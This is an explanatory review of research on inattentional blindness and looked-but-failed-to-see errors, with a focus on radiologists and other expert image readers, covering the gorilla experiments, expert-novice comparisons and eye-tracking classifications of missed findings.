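# Inattentional blindness and looked-but-failed-to-see errors in expert image readers

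## What it means to look at something and fail to see it

A doctor places a catheter in a large vein by threading in a thin guidewire, sliding the catheter along it and pulling the wire back out. A wire left in the patient is obvious to a radiologist who searches for it. But Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, cite a case in which radiologists, emergency physicians and intensive-care doctors all missed one on chest X-rays and CT scans.

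Psychologists have two terms for misses of this kind. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice a fully visible, unexpected object while one's attention is on another task. A *looked-but-failed-to-see error* is any failure to respond to a clearly visible item in front of one's eyes, expected or not. This second term includes every case of inattentional blindness, along with many errors that don't involve surprise. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, give the example of a laboratory search for a letter T among Ls. The person knows what to look for, and the letters stay on the screen until the person answers, yet people typically miss the T on 5 to 10 percent of the trials that contain one. Missing a typo during careful proofreading is also a looked-but-failed-to-see error.

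Both sorts of error matter to a *reader*, the field's term for someone who interprets images professionally, such as a radiologist. A reader can miss a tumour that the referring doctor asked about or a wire that nobody asked about.

### Where the two terms come from

The wider term, "looked but failed to see", comes from research on road collisions. Drivers interviewed after a crash often insist that they looked at the place where the pedestrian or motorcyclist was but saw nobody there. *Sorry, Mate, I Didn't See You*, a review of research on the error, takes its title from an excuse common enough to have its own acronym, SMIDSY. Drivers also fail to notice traffic lights, pedestrian crossings and even parked semi-trailers.

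Wolfe and colleagues say that poor eyesight does not explain these collisions and that, for the most part, darkness does not either. Brown (2002), in *A review of the 'looked but failed to see' accident causation factor*, found that most accidents given this label happened in daylight and mostly involved a failure to give way or to avoid an object in the road. Brown attributed the genuine cases to selective attention and to limits on how much information a person can process, but he was less sure how many cases were genuine. A driver at fault has an obvious reason to say "I looked", and a police officer with no better explanation may tick the box by default. Brown wanted research on how often each of these happens. Langham, Hole and colleagues (2002), in *An analysis of 'looked but failed to see' accidents*, similarly complained that earlier studies of drivers who run into vehicles parked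 on the hard shoulder of a motorway had relied on the drivers' own accounts. A roadside interview cannot establish where a driver's eyes were pointing, let alone what the driver was attending to, so answering those questions requires an experiment.

The psychologists Arien Mack and Irvin Rock coined the narrower term and made it the title of their 1998 book, *Inattentional Blindness*. They wanted to know how much of a scene people perceive when they give it no attention at all, which older methods could not show. In the listening experiments of the 1950s, people followed one stream of speech, ignored another and often missed what went on in the ignored one. But they knew the second stream was there and could have given it some attention, if only to shut it out. Mack and Rock avoided this problem by showing participants an object they had no reason to expect, and so no reason to watch for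 or ignore.

### How the experiments work

An inattentional-blindness experiment begins with a primary task that keeps the participant busy. In Mack and Rock's experiment, a large cross flashes briefly on a screen and the participant judges whether its horizontal or vertical arm is longer. Nothing else appears in the first three trials. On the fourth, the *critical trial*, another object appears with the cross, and immediately afterwards the experimenter asks whether the participant saw anything other than the cross.

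Two more trials serve as controls. In the first, the participant judges the cross again but with a hint that something else might appear, so attention is divided. In the second, the participant ignores the cross and only looks for the object. Nearly everyone can then report it, which shows that the object was visible and that people didn't miss it earlier because of its size or contrast. Simons and Chabris (1999) explain in *Gorillas in our midst* that the amount of inattentional blindness is the share of people who notice the object with full attention minus the share who notice it on the critical trial. If 95 percent noticed it with full attention and 60 percent on the critical trial, inattention would account for 35 percentage points.

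Between 25 and 75 percent of participants typically miss the object, depending on where it and the cross appear. About a quarter miss it when the cross appears where they are looking and the object a little to one side, but about three quarters miss it when the object appears exactly where they are looking and the cross to one side. This shows that looking at something and attending to it are separate acts. Simons and Chabris suggest that participants had to shift their attention from the centre of gaze to the cross, and may have suppressed whatever was at the centre.

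Mack and Rock also varied the object. A distinctive colour, orientation or movement did not help participants notice it, although psychologists had thought that people pick up such features without attention. Meaning sometimes helped. Participants usually noticed their own name or a smiley face, but tended to miss the name if a single letter was changed.

Seeing a flash on an almost empty screen is very different from everyday seeing, so Simons and Chabris wanted to know whether people would also miss something large that stayed in view for several seconds. They took up an older method of the psychologist Ulric Neisser. In his best-known film, two teams pass basketballs, the viewer presses a key each time one of the teams makes a pass, and a woman with an open umbrella walks across the court. Only six of 28 first-time viewers reported her. People who watched without tracking passes always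 noticed her, an observation that serves the same purpose as the full-attention trial. But Neisser had superimposed several transparent films, and many psychologists suspected that the resulting ghostly look explained the misses.

Simons and Chabris therefore made transparent films of the old kind and ordinary ones with all the actors filmed together by one camera. Each film lasted 75 seconds and showed three players in white and three in black, each team passing its own ball. Observers silently counted one team's passes or, in a harder version, kept separate counts of its bounce passes and aerial passes. After 44 to 48 seconds, either the woman with the umbrella or a woman in a full gorilla costume walked through the game for five seconds. The two kinds of film, two intruders, two teams and two levels of difficulty made sixteen combinations. Twelve observers saw each combination, and no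 one saw more than one.

Simons and Chabris asked increasingly specific questions in a fixed order. They first asked whether the observer had noticed anything unusual, then anything other than the six players, then anyone else, and finally whether the observer had seen a gorilla (or a woman carrying an umbrella) walk across the screen. This sequence was meant to catch people who saw the event but did not think it worth mentioning. Only one observer who said no to the first question reported the event in answer to a later one. Simons and Chabris also asked whether observers had heard of experiments like this, and discarded the data of 14 who had. After these and other exclusions, mostly for lost or badly recorded counts, 192 of the 228 observers remained.

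Of these, 46 percent missed the event. The doubters were partly right about the transparent films, since 58 percent of those who watched them missed it, but so did 33 percent of those who watched the ordinary films. A harder counting task raised the miss rate from 36 to 55 percent. More people missed the gorilla than the umbrella woman (56 against 35 percent). The gorilla was black, and 58 percent of those who followed the team in black shirts noticed it, against 27 percent of those who followed the team in white.

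The result is usually summarized as "half of people miss the gorilla", which is accurate as a rough average, but the noticing rate in individual conditions ranged from 8 to 100 percent. The most famous scene, in which the gorilla stops in the middle of the game, faces the camera and thumps its chest, comes from an extra condition with only twelve observers. Six of them noticed the gorilla, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 to 79 percent for the true rate. The experiment leaves little doubt that many people miss a large, bizarre event in plain view, but its noticing rates can't be assumed to hold for another task or profession.

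Small samples are a persistent problem in studies of inattentional blindness, because each participant can be surprised only once and so gives only one yes-or-no result. Rensink (2000), in *When Good Observers Go Bad*, a commentary on Mack and Rock's book, points to their finding that the blindness vanishes as soon as observers suspect a test on the extra object. By contrast, *change blindness*, the failure to notice that something in a scene has changed during an eye movement or a flicker of the picture, often persists even when people know a change is coming, have been told to find it and have practised. Needing a new participant for every result is a nuisance when the participants are students, but it limits what researchers can learn about radiologists, who are few and busy.

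Hults and colleagues set three conditions that a study must meet for its misses to count as inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, so if a study contains several such objects, only the first is a clean test. Participants must be able to do the primary task without detecting the object. The experimenter must also measure noticing directly, by asking participants about the object or recording an action that leaves no doubt they noticed it.

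Hults and colleagues grant that a patient with a wire in a vein will not care which label applies, but they give practical reasons for applying the labels strictly. People who do well on standard tests of attention and memory also do well at dividing their attention, so an employer could in principle select for that ability. Noticing the truly unexpected may not be an ability. A meta-analysis they cite, covering 38 articles with 74 samples, found little connection between cognitive test scores and who sees the unexpected object. If so, hiring people who score well would reduce some kinds of miss but have little effect on inattentional blindness.

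### What a radiologist does with a scan

A computed tomography (CT) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer turns the measurements into cross-sectional slices. The reader scrolls through the stack on a screen, each slice replacing the one before. *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of reading errors, summarises an experiment in which every chest scan consisted of 100 to 500 images.

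Those scans contained an average of ten *lung nodules* each. A nodule is a small, roundish spot of denser tissue that looks bright against the dark lung at the usual display setting. It may be an early cancer, though many nodules are harmless. A blood vessel passing through the slice can also look like a small bright dot. Readers can tell the two apart by scrolling, because a vessel continues from slice to slice while a nodule grows and then disappears within a few slices.

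The reason for ordering a scan, called the *clinical question*, shapes how a radiologist searches it. A lung nodule is the target if the question is cancer, but if the question is pneumonia, the same nodule is an *incidental finding*, an abnormality unrelated to the question. Radiologists normally have to report incidental findings too. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of eye tracking's contributions to the field, they train to detect these findings and may have search routines for the purpose. How much to report is disputed, since many incidental findings need no treatment and lead only to worry and further tests. But failing to report one that later proves serious is a frequent cause of malpractice suits.

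Incidental findings are hard to classify under the two definitions. A reader checking a scan for pneumonia is not mainly looking for a nodule, but knows that one might be there. Wolfe and colleagues therefore place the nodule between the T among the Ls, which people search for deliberately, and a gorilla, which no radiologist considers a possibility. Hults and colleagues are stricter, arguing that if readers are told to look for a fracture and report anything else abnormal, then finding other abnormalities is part of the task, and missing one is not a clear case of inattentional blindness. By that criterion, many missed incidental findings are some other kind of looked-but-failed-to-see error. A forgotten guidewire is probably closer to the gorilla, but a case report cannot establish what the doctors who missed it were prepared to find.

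When such a miss reaches court, the argument is often about whether the finding was *retrospectively visible*, meaning plain to see once someone has pointed it out. This test resembles the full-attention trial but is weaker, because Mack and Rock's participants still had to find the object themselves. An expert witness who already knows the diagnosis and has an arrow marking the finding on the right slice has a far easier job than the first reader had.

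Researchers can record where a reader looks, which is part of what a court has to guess. The eyes jump across an image and pause between jumps for about 200 to 250 milliseconds, so that one spot falls on the sharpest part of the retina. Each pause is a *fixation*. An eye tracker uses a camera to record the location and length of every fixation, and the total time the eyes rest on a region is its *dwell time*. At four fixations a second, a single fixation on each of 500 slices would take about two minutes, and one fixation does not cover a slice.

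Eye-tracking records let a researcher separate readers who never looked near an abnormality from those who looked at it and did not report it. Such records showed that more than half of the radiologists who missed a gorilla in a lung scan had looked directly at it. Eye tracking alone cannot show much more, because it records where people look, and people can miss an object they are looking directly at, as most of Mack and Rock's participants did.

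### Sensitivity and criterion

A reader's decision that there is "nothing there" depends on both sensitivity and criterion. *Sensitivity* is how well the reader can tell signal from noise, such as a nodule from a vessel that looks like one. The *criterion* is how much evidence the reader requires before saying yes. Suppose two equally sensitive radiologists examine the same images, but one is more cautious and reports only the spots she is nearly sure of. She will miss more nodules than her colleague but also raise fewer false alarms. If she relaxes her criterion, she will find more nodules but also call more healthy tissue suspicious. Only better sensitivity would let her find more nodules without raising more false alarms.

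Medical papers often use "sensitivity" in another sense, to mean the share of diseased cases that a reader or test detects. That share rises when a reader simply becomes more willing to call a case diseased, so a higher share does not prove that the reader sees better.

The classic inattentional-blindness experiment cannot separate sensitivity from criterion, because the object is present on every participant's critical trial, so there is no measure of how often people would report seeing something when nothing was there. In *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023) report experiments that add trials without the object. They conclude that people are conservative when they say whether they noticed anything, so some misses come from too strict a criterion. Instruction, or a change in the penalty for a wrong answer, can shift a reader's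 criterion. But if the evidence never reached the reader in usable form, the image or the way the reader searches it has to change.

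## Experiments on radiologists and whether experience protects them

The people who missed the gorilla in the basketball film were doing an unfamiliar task, whereas radiologists have years of practice at searching lung scans for nodules. That practice might help them notice something unexpected by leaving more attention for the rest of the image, or it might hinder them by making them better at ignoring the rest. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* by putting a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan.

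### A gorilla among the nodules

Drew and colleagues had 24 radiologists search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. The radiologists had about three minutes for each scan and could scroll through it freely. The last scan had 239 slices, and on five of them the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla close to a nodule. The picture measured 29 by 50 millimetres, about the size of a matchbook, and was 48 times the size of the average nodule. It faded in and then out over those slices. Afterwards the radiologists answered three increasingly specific questions about what they had noticed.

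Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, a miss rate of 83 percent. With so few participants, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 63 to 95 percent, but even 63 percent would be a high miss rate for an object of that size.

Control observers who knew to look for the gorilla were correct 88 percent of the time, so poor visibility does not explain the result. Haste does not explain it either, since the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained the gorilla, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. The eye tracker showed that 12 of the 20 who missed the gorilla had looked at its location, for 547 milliseconds on average. That is long enough for two fixations, though perhaps not for recognising something one isn't searching for. "Looked but failed to see" fairly describes those 12 misses, but it is doubtful for the other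 eight radiologists, who never looked straight at the gorilla. The data are also evidence against satisfaction of search, in which a reader finds one abnormality and then misses another, as the cause.

A radiologist who does not report the gorilla may still have taken in something of it. In the experiments described in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people who denied noticing an object could still, as a group, report its location, colour and shape. Those experiments did not involve image readers, and nobody has shown that the same holds for the gorilla in the scan. Still, it is safer to say that the 20 radiologists did not report the gorilla than that they did not see it.

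This was a clean test by the standards of medical research on the subject. Of the 14 papers Hults and colleagues reviewed, it was one of only two about which they had just one reservation. Their reservation was that the paper does not specify which answers counted as noticing.

But a radiologist who misses a gorilla might still notice an unexpected tumour. Radiologists never need to find gorillas, and training may have sharpened their attention only for things that occur in patients. Laboratory studies had also shown that people notice an unexpected object more often when it looks like what they are searching for or belongs to the same category.

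### A breast cancer that nobody was looking for

Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, tested that possibility with a patient's scan that one of them had come across in his clinical practice. It showed 11 lung nodules, a breast mass and *lymphadenopathy* (enlarged or otherwise abnormal lymph nodes). The mass appeared on 17 of the 66 slices and measured 9.1 centimetres at its widest, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules. The researchers chose the case because the mass and the lymphadenopathy were both clearly visible at the display setting for lungs.

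The researchers recruited 50 radiologists at a hospital in Salt Lake City, a hospital in Sydney and the meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Half were residents (doctors still training in radiology), and nearly all the others were fully qualified. The radiologists had left medical school between six months and 42 years earlier, with an average of 12 years. Each read a practice scan and then six more, three of which contained no nodules. The researchers asked them to click on every nodule of at least three millimetres, but did not mention other abnormalities or provide any information about the patients.

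The scan with the breast mass always came last. Participants then answered four yes-or-no questions about whether this final case seemed different from the others, contained any other medically relevant findings, showed signs of breast cancer, and showed signs of lymphadenopathy.

Thirty-three of the 50 radiologists (66 percent) missed the breast mass, and 15 (30 percent) missed the lymph nodes. These rates may be slightly too low because the last two questions named the findings, which may have led some radiologists to say yes. Three of the 17 who reported the mass and six of the 35 who reported the lymph nodes had answered no to at least one of the general questions. If all of these were misses, the miss rates would be 72 percent for the mass and 42 percent for the lymph nodes.

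Williams and colleagues then tested how often radiologists would find the same abnormalities when they weren't concentrating on nodules. In a second study, 30 other radiologists viewed the critical scan and a normal one online, on their own computers. For each scan, they ticked whatever they thought was present from a list: lung nodules, a breast mass, lymphadenopathy, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blocked artery in the lung) or no major findings. Only one of the 30 missed the breast mass, and three missed the lymphadenopathy.

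This comparison shows that radiologists can see both findings when they have a reason to consider them, but not how many they would have found if simply told to report anything wrong, because the list prompted them. Even a radiologist who had not thought about the breast would read "a breast mass" among the options. The second group also had only two scans to read, was more senior on the whole, and worked in different conditions. So the 63-point gap in misses of the breast mass is partly an effect of searching only for nodules and partly an effect of the hint, and the two studies can't separate these effects.

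Ordinary clinical reading lies somewhere between the two studies. Radiologists at work must look for more than nodules, but nobody gives them a short list that includes the correct answer. The 66 percent figure measures how often radiologists missed a large breast cancer on a chest scan while following an instruction to search for one kind of object, so it does not estimate how often they overlook one in ordinary practice.

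The eye-tracking data also leave it unclear what kind of miss this was. Radiologists who missed the mass looked at it for an average of only 0.5 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who reported it. With an average that low, some may have hardly looked at it at all. Hults and colleagues suggest that radiologists might not have looked there because the mass lay outside the chest wall and they were searching for nodules inside it. If they are right, some radiologists missed the cancer because they kept their eyes on the lungs, which is a sensible way to look for lung nodules. Nor can the data prove that looking longer led the others to notice the mass, because a reader who notices a mass will naturally keep looking at it. The difference in viewing time is itself uncertain, because it passed the usual test of statistical significance but not the stricter threshold for evidence that Williams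 and colleagues applied.

By Hults and colleagues' strict criteria, these misses are not a clear case of inattentional blindness, because such findings sometimes appear on chest scans and this scan contained two of them. Williams and colleagues think the result matters because radiologists have a professional duty to find such things. Two thirds of the radiologists missed an unexpected tumour despite having every incentive to catch it.

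### Other tests with X-rays and scans

In an earlier demonstration, the radiologist James Potchen showed radiologists a chest X-ray of a patient who lacked a collarbone, and about 60 percent failed to notice. Unlike the gorilla, a missing bone leaves nothing to look at, so a reader can detect it only by comparing the image with what should be there.

The largest study found the lowest noticing rate. For *Inattentional blindness in anesthesiology* (2021), De Cassai, Negro and colleagues posted a survey on Facebook in May 2021 and analysed answers from 699 anaesthesia doctors from 17 countries. The survey presented five imaginary patients due for day surgery, each with a medical history, a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram and blood results, and asked how the doctor would manage the anaesthetic. The fifth X-ray had a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart, and 34 doctors (4.9 percent)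 reported it.

That figure probably overstates the blindness. The X-ray was one of several items in a file, and the doctors were not radiologists. More importantly, the survey ended by inviting comments on the last case, and the researchers counted doctors as noticing if they mentioned an animal or something abnormal in the heart's shadow. A doctor who saw a vaguely ape-like patch but didn't think it worth mentioning would have been counted as missing it. Drew and colleagues, by contrast, questioned their radiologists directly.

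In another experiment that Hults and colleagues review, 51 chiropractic students looked at 20 X-rays projected on a screen. Three of the X-rays contained a gorilla, each at a different level of visibility. Five students noticed the faintest gorilla, and ten noticed each of the two clearer ones. Each student viewed all three gorilla images, so only the first was a clean test, and the published results don't separate it from the others.

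The last of these studies comes closest to a radiologist's daily work, and its result doesn't fit the pattern. Radiologists read eight abdominal CT scans, four normal, two with a kidney abnormality and two with a liver abnormality. Eighteen readers believed that the patients were liver donors and 19 that they were kidney donors, which makes 37, but Hults and colleagues' summary table lists 74. Readers examined the cued organ more thoroughly, but on average they found 44 percent of the abnormalities and did no better in the cued organ than in the other one.

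Readers did not miss more abnormalities in the uncued organ, which suggests that narrowing the search doesn't always blind them to everything else. One possible reason is that they were asked to report any region of concern, whereas the radiologists in the breast-cancer experiment were told only to mark nodules. Another is that readers who found one abnormality outside the cued organ learned to expect others, and the published account doesn't give results for the first one alone. The study suggests that knowing the purpose of a scan blinds readers less than being told to look for a single thing, but it is too small and too loosely reported to prove this.

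Hults and colleagues searched research databases in October 2022 and found only five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology. These were the gorilla and breast-cancer experiments, the anaesthesia survey, the study of chiropractic students and the abdominal study. Only two of the five both tested radiologists and reported how many noticed the unexpected object.

### Comparing experts with novices

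Drew and colleagues also showed their scans to 25 people with no medical training, and all 25 missed the gorilla. Four of the 24 radiologists had noticed it, so experience seems to have helped a little. The difference has a p-value of .0497, which means that if the groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twenty. This is just below .05, the conventional cutoff for statistical significance, and the result would not have been significant if one fewer radiologist had noticed the gorilla.

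Even a more reliable difference between radiologists and novices would be hard to interpret. As Williams and colleagues point out, the novices are struggling with a task they learned minutes earlier. They may miss the gorilla for that reason, and not because radiologists are especially good at noticing surprises. A better test compares people who all know the task but have practised it for different lengths of time.

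In their own experiment, experience made no detectable difference to whether radiologists reported the breast mass. Those who missed it had been out of medical school for about as long as those who reported it. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than the others, and readers who were good at finding nodules were no more likely to find the mass than readers who were bad at it. The evidence was too weak to show whether the number of chest scans a radiologist read each week made a difference.

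A finding of "no difference" can mean that none exists or that the study was too small to detect one. To help distinguish these, Williams and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 3.35 for years of experience, meaning the data were 3.35 times as likely if experience made no difference as if it made one. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, in this case that experience has no effect.

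Researchers have also compared experts with novices in other professions. Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, collected 14 samples in which both groups did a task from the experts' own field. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, later added an experiment on fingerprint analysts. The table shows how many people noticed the unexpected object in some of these experiments.

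| Experts and novices | Unexpected object | Experts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists; untrained people | Gorilla in a lung scan | 4 of 24 (17%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Basketball players; students | Gorilla in the basketball film | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Police officers; trainees | Gun on a dashboard | 50 of 75 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| Resuscitation experts; people with basic or no training | Disconnected oxygen supply | 13 of 43 (30%) | 11 of 56 (20%) |
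| Security-camera operators; civilians | Woman leaving a parcel | 17 of 43 (40%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Security-camera operators; civilians | Pirate | 10 of 41 (24%) | 8 of 43 (19%) |
| Paramedics with driver training; ordinary drivers | Pedestrian | 36 of 65 (55%) | 40 of 95 (42%) |
| Paramedics with driver training; ordinary drivers | Rubbish bin | 0 of 32 (0%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Anaesthesiologists; medical students | Patient's head moving | 13 of 31 (42%) | 38 of 46 (83%) |
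| Fingerprint analysts; untrained people | Small gorilla in a print | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Fingerprint analysts; untrained people | Large gorilla in a print | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The police experiment provides the best evidence that experience protects people from inattentional blindness. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, Simons and Schlosser (2017) had officers and trainees approach a driver who had run a stop sign. An unloaded pistol lay in plain view on the passenger side of the dashboard. The officers had an average of 12 years on patrol, and the trainees were in their fifth or sixth week at the academy. A third of the officers missed the gun, compared with 58 percent of the trainees. With 175 participants, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

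The officers may not have been better at noticing the unexpected. Someone who has stopped cars for 12 years may well check for weapons out of habit, in which case the gun would have surprised the officers less than the trainees. Hults and colleagues make the general point that training can change how people search, so that they look for things they once would not have expected. This would help a police officer or a radiologist, but only with the things they had been trained to look for.

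That explanation does not work for the basketball players. When the sports scientist Daniel Memmert showed them the gorilla film in 2006, they had no more reason than the students to expect a gorilla. They had played for about 12 years, so following the ball was presumably easier for them. This result is the best support for the idea that skill at the main task leaves attention to spare, although it comes from two groups of 24.

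Experience didn't help in the study closest to security screening, *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* (Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer, 2014). The participants were 84 infantry soldiers who regularly monitored security cameras and 87 civilians who never had. They watched footage of an alleyway and had to describe anything suspicious aloud. In the crucial scene, four people quarrelled, did what looked like a drug deal and stole a bicycle. Behind them, for nine seconds, a woman either left a parcel on the ground or stood dressed as a pirate, with an eye patch and a parrot on her shoulder. Twenty other people watched the film specifically to find her, and all of them did.

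Two thirds of the participants missed her, and the soldiers did no better than the civilians. More experienced soldiers also did no better than less experienced ones. The figures depend somewhat on what counts as noticing. Some participants had seen somebody in the background but described the person wrongly, including one who reported a "man with a saxophone". When Näsholm and colleagues counted any mention of a background figure, the overall miss rate fell to 39 percent, but the groups still did not differ reliably.

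The soldiers are an imperfect stand-in for professional image readers. By a conservative estimate, they had an average of 250 hours of monitoring experience, or about six working weeks. They gained it on military duty, and it may not transfer to spotting a bicycle theft in an alley.

Anaesthesiologists did much worse than students in an experiment by Ho and colleagues (2017). Both groups watched a video of simulated bowel surgery on a patient with sepsis and reported any abnormalities, with a list of normal heart and breathing values for reference. During the video, the patient's head moved and a catheter in a central vein leaked. The head movement was missed by 58 percent of the anaesthesiologists but only 17 percent of the students. Only 23 percent of the anaesthesiologists and 39 percent of the students noticed the leak.

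Because participants were told to report any abnormality, this is a poor test of inattentional blindness in the strict sense. The result is still a serious challenge to the belief that experience protects, because a moving patient, unlike a gorilla, is a rare but possible event in an operating theatre, and the people with the most practice at watching patients tended to miss it.

### Spare capacity or a narrower filter

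There are two main accounts of how experience should affect people's ability to notice surprises. On the spare-capacity account, practice makes the main task easier, which leaves more attention for everything else, so experts should notice more surprises than novices. On the filter account, practice teaches people which parts of an image carry information and which they can safely ignore. This should make experts notice fewer surprises than novices, at least when the surprise resembles something they have learned to ignore.

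The spare-capacity account needs two things to be true. The first is that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object when their main task is easier. Good evidence supports this, including the basketball film, in which more people missed the unexpected object when the counting task was harder. It seems to hold for medical experts too. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation with a swab visible near the edge of the scene. Sixteen of the 34 who simply watched noticed the swab, compared with only three of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments. But about nine in ten people in each condition noticed a suture in the middle of the scene.

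The account also requires experts to find the task less demanding, and Ekelund and colleagues think it fails on this point. Experts perform better than novices, but that doesn't mean they work less hard. A task frees attention only once it has become partly automatic. The radiologists in the gorilla experiment found 55 percent of the nodules, and those in the breast-cancer experiment found 58 percent, so searching for nodules was evidently still difficult for them and may have left them no attention to spare.

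This also explains why the readers who were best at finding nodules were no better at noticing the breast mass. If what matters is how hard a person is working, skilled and less skilled readers will miss equally much when both are concentrating fully. The result therefore counts against the idea that skill protects readers, but it doesn't show that spare attention is useless. To test whether spare attention helps, researchers would have to give radiologists a task that they can do almost without thinking and that novices cannot.

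Robson and Tangen designed their fingerprint experiment to test the two accounts against each other. Forty professional analysts and 40 untrained people each compared six pairs of fingerprints and decided whether each pair came from the same finger. One print in the last pair contained an image of a gorilla. For half the participants, the gorilla was one centimetre high and near the edge of the print, in a smudged or unremarkable area. For the other half, it covered nearly the whole print, and its outline was made of thickened ridges, as if the finger had pressed harder there.

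Pressure varies every time a finger touches a surface, so fingerprint analysts learn to disregard it. If experience narrows the filter, they should miss the large gorilla more often than novices do, and they did. Two of 20 analysts noticed it, compared with nine of 20 novices. The groups did not differ significantly on the small gorilla. The analysts were not careless, since they spent about twice as long on the last pair as the novices did. They also judged 93 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with 69 percent for the novices, and never declared a match between prints from different people.

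The groups also differed in age, averaging 43 for the analysts and 22 for the novices, and the analysts may have cared more about getting the match right. Robson and Tangen reply that age or motivation should have made the analysts worse at noticing both gorillas, whereas slightly more analysts than novices noticed the small one. A greater weakness is that the result depends on who counts as having noticed the gorilla. It appears when the count includes people who mentioned the gorilla only after a follow-up question, but there is no significant difference when the count is limited to those who brought it up during the comparison itself. Robson and Tangen prefer the broader count because everyone who claimed to have seen the gorilla could describe it and say where it was.

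The paramedics' results support the same conclusion. They looked at photographs of road scenes and judged whether each was safe for the driver. They noticed an unexpected pedestrian somewhat more often than ordinary drivers did, but none of the paramedics noticed an unexpected rubbish bin. This makes sense if driver training teaches people to attend to things that could step into the road and ignore things that could not.

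The filter account is harder to apply to the anaesthesiologists. They may have concentrated on the heart and breathing, as their job and the list of normal values encouraged, and filtered out the rest of the scene. Ho and colleagues suggest that students may be less selective because they have less experience in telling signal from noise. But filtering out a patient's movement could seriously harm the patient, whereas a fingerprint analyst loses nothing by filtering out smudges.

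The accounts are compatible, since experience could free some attention and also make a person more selective about where it goes, and the balance could differ from one object to the next. On this view, experts should have their greatest advantage with objects that matter in their field. Ekelund and colleagues sorted their samples into nine where the object was relevant to the experts' work and five where it was not. The expert advantage was, if anything, larger for the irrelevant objects. The researchers caution that five small samples can't support a firm conclusion, but the filter account remains unproven as a general rule.

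### What the numbers allow

Across all 14 samples, which included 1,153 people, 62 percent of novices and 56 percent of experts missed the unexpected object. To combine the samples properly, Ekelund and colleagues calculated an average odds ratio, the experts' odds of noticing the object divided by the novices' odds. It was 1.33, where 1 means no difference, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 2.28. If 38 percent of novices notice an object, the best estimate for experts is about 45 percent, but the average could plausibly be anything from 32 to 58 percent. The data are therefore compatible with expertise being a small disadvantage, having no effect or giving a useful degree of protection.

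The results also differ from one experiment to the next by more than chance would explain. Ekelund and colleagues estimate that the true odds ratio in a new experiment could lie between 0.26 and 6.76. If 38 percent of novices notice, as before, between 14 and 81 percent of experts would. A single estimate of the effect of expertise is of little use when the range is that wide, and the police and the anaesthesiologists may be different cases.

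It is also uncertain whether experience protects radiologists. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 17 readers reported the breast mass and 33 missed it. With groups of that size, and experience ranging from six months to 42 years, the groups' average experience could have differed by seven or eight years in either direction without the experiment detecting it. The result rules out the idea that senior radiologists are more or less immune, but the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

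Ekelund and colleagues calculate that an experiment would need over 500 experts and 500 novices to detect an effect as small as the average one with reasonable reliability. The median experiment in their collection had 73 participants in total. The anaesthesia survey comes nearest to the required size, but only 34 of its 699 doctors reported the gorilla, which leaves very few to compare. Residents reported it more often than qualified anaesthesiologists (7.2 versus 4.2 percent), the opposite of what we would expect if experience protected them, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

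## Where readers look and how much one glance takes in

A radiologist can miss a tumour because she never looked at it, or because she examined it and judged it harmless. Looking at more of the image might help with the first error but not the second. A miss rate counts both errors in the same way, so researchers have used eye tracking since the 1970s to separate them.

### Three kinds of miss

In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, then sorted the missed nodules by how long each clinician had looked at them. A miss was a *search error* if the eyes never landed on the nodule, a *recognition error* if they landed there briefly and moved on, and a *decision error* if they stayed for a long time or kept coming back. The researchers reasoned that a reader who keeps looking at a spot has registered, consciously or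 not, that it deserves attention, and must then have judged it wrongly.

*Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* attributes about 30 percent of the misses to search errors, 25 percent to recognition errors and 45 percent to decision errors. The clinicians had therefore looked at about 70 percent of the nodules they failed to report. On these figures, looking everywhere would prevent at most about 30 percent of misses, and fewer if readers failed to recognise some of the additional nodules.

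Later studies of X-rays found broadly similar proportions. In *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, Van De Luecht and Reed (2021) reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of lung-nodule detection and put decision errors at 30 to 45 percent. In mammography, researchers attribute 24 to 36 percent of missed targets to radiologists not searching the right area, according to *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*.

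The mix of errors is different for other kinds of image. In one form of virtual colonoscopy, the reader moves through a computer reconstruction of the inside of the colon. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, a review of research on three-dimensional scans, describes a study of this method in which most misses were recognition errors and search errors were rare. One likely reason is that the view moves down a tube, so everything on the wall passes close to where the reader is looking.

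### Separating a short look from a long one

The scheme needs a time limit to separate recognition errors from decision errors. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts it at about half a second, while other researchers use a full second. Some limit makes sense because readers look longer at the places they report. In the X-ray studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, readers made 50 to 80 percent of their correct decisions to pass over normal tissue within the first second. They looked for more than three seconds at 80 percent of the spots they reported, rightly or wrongly.

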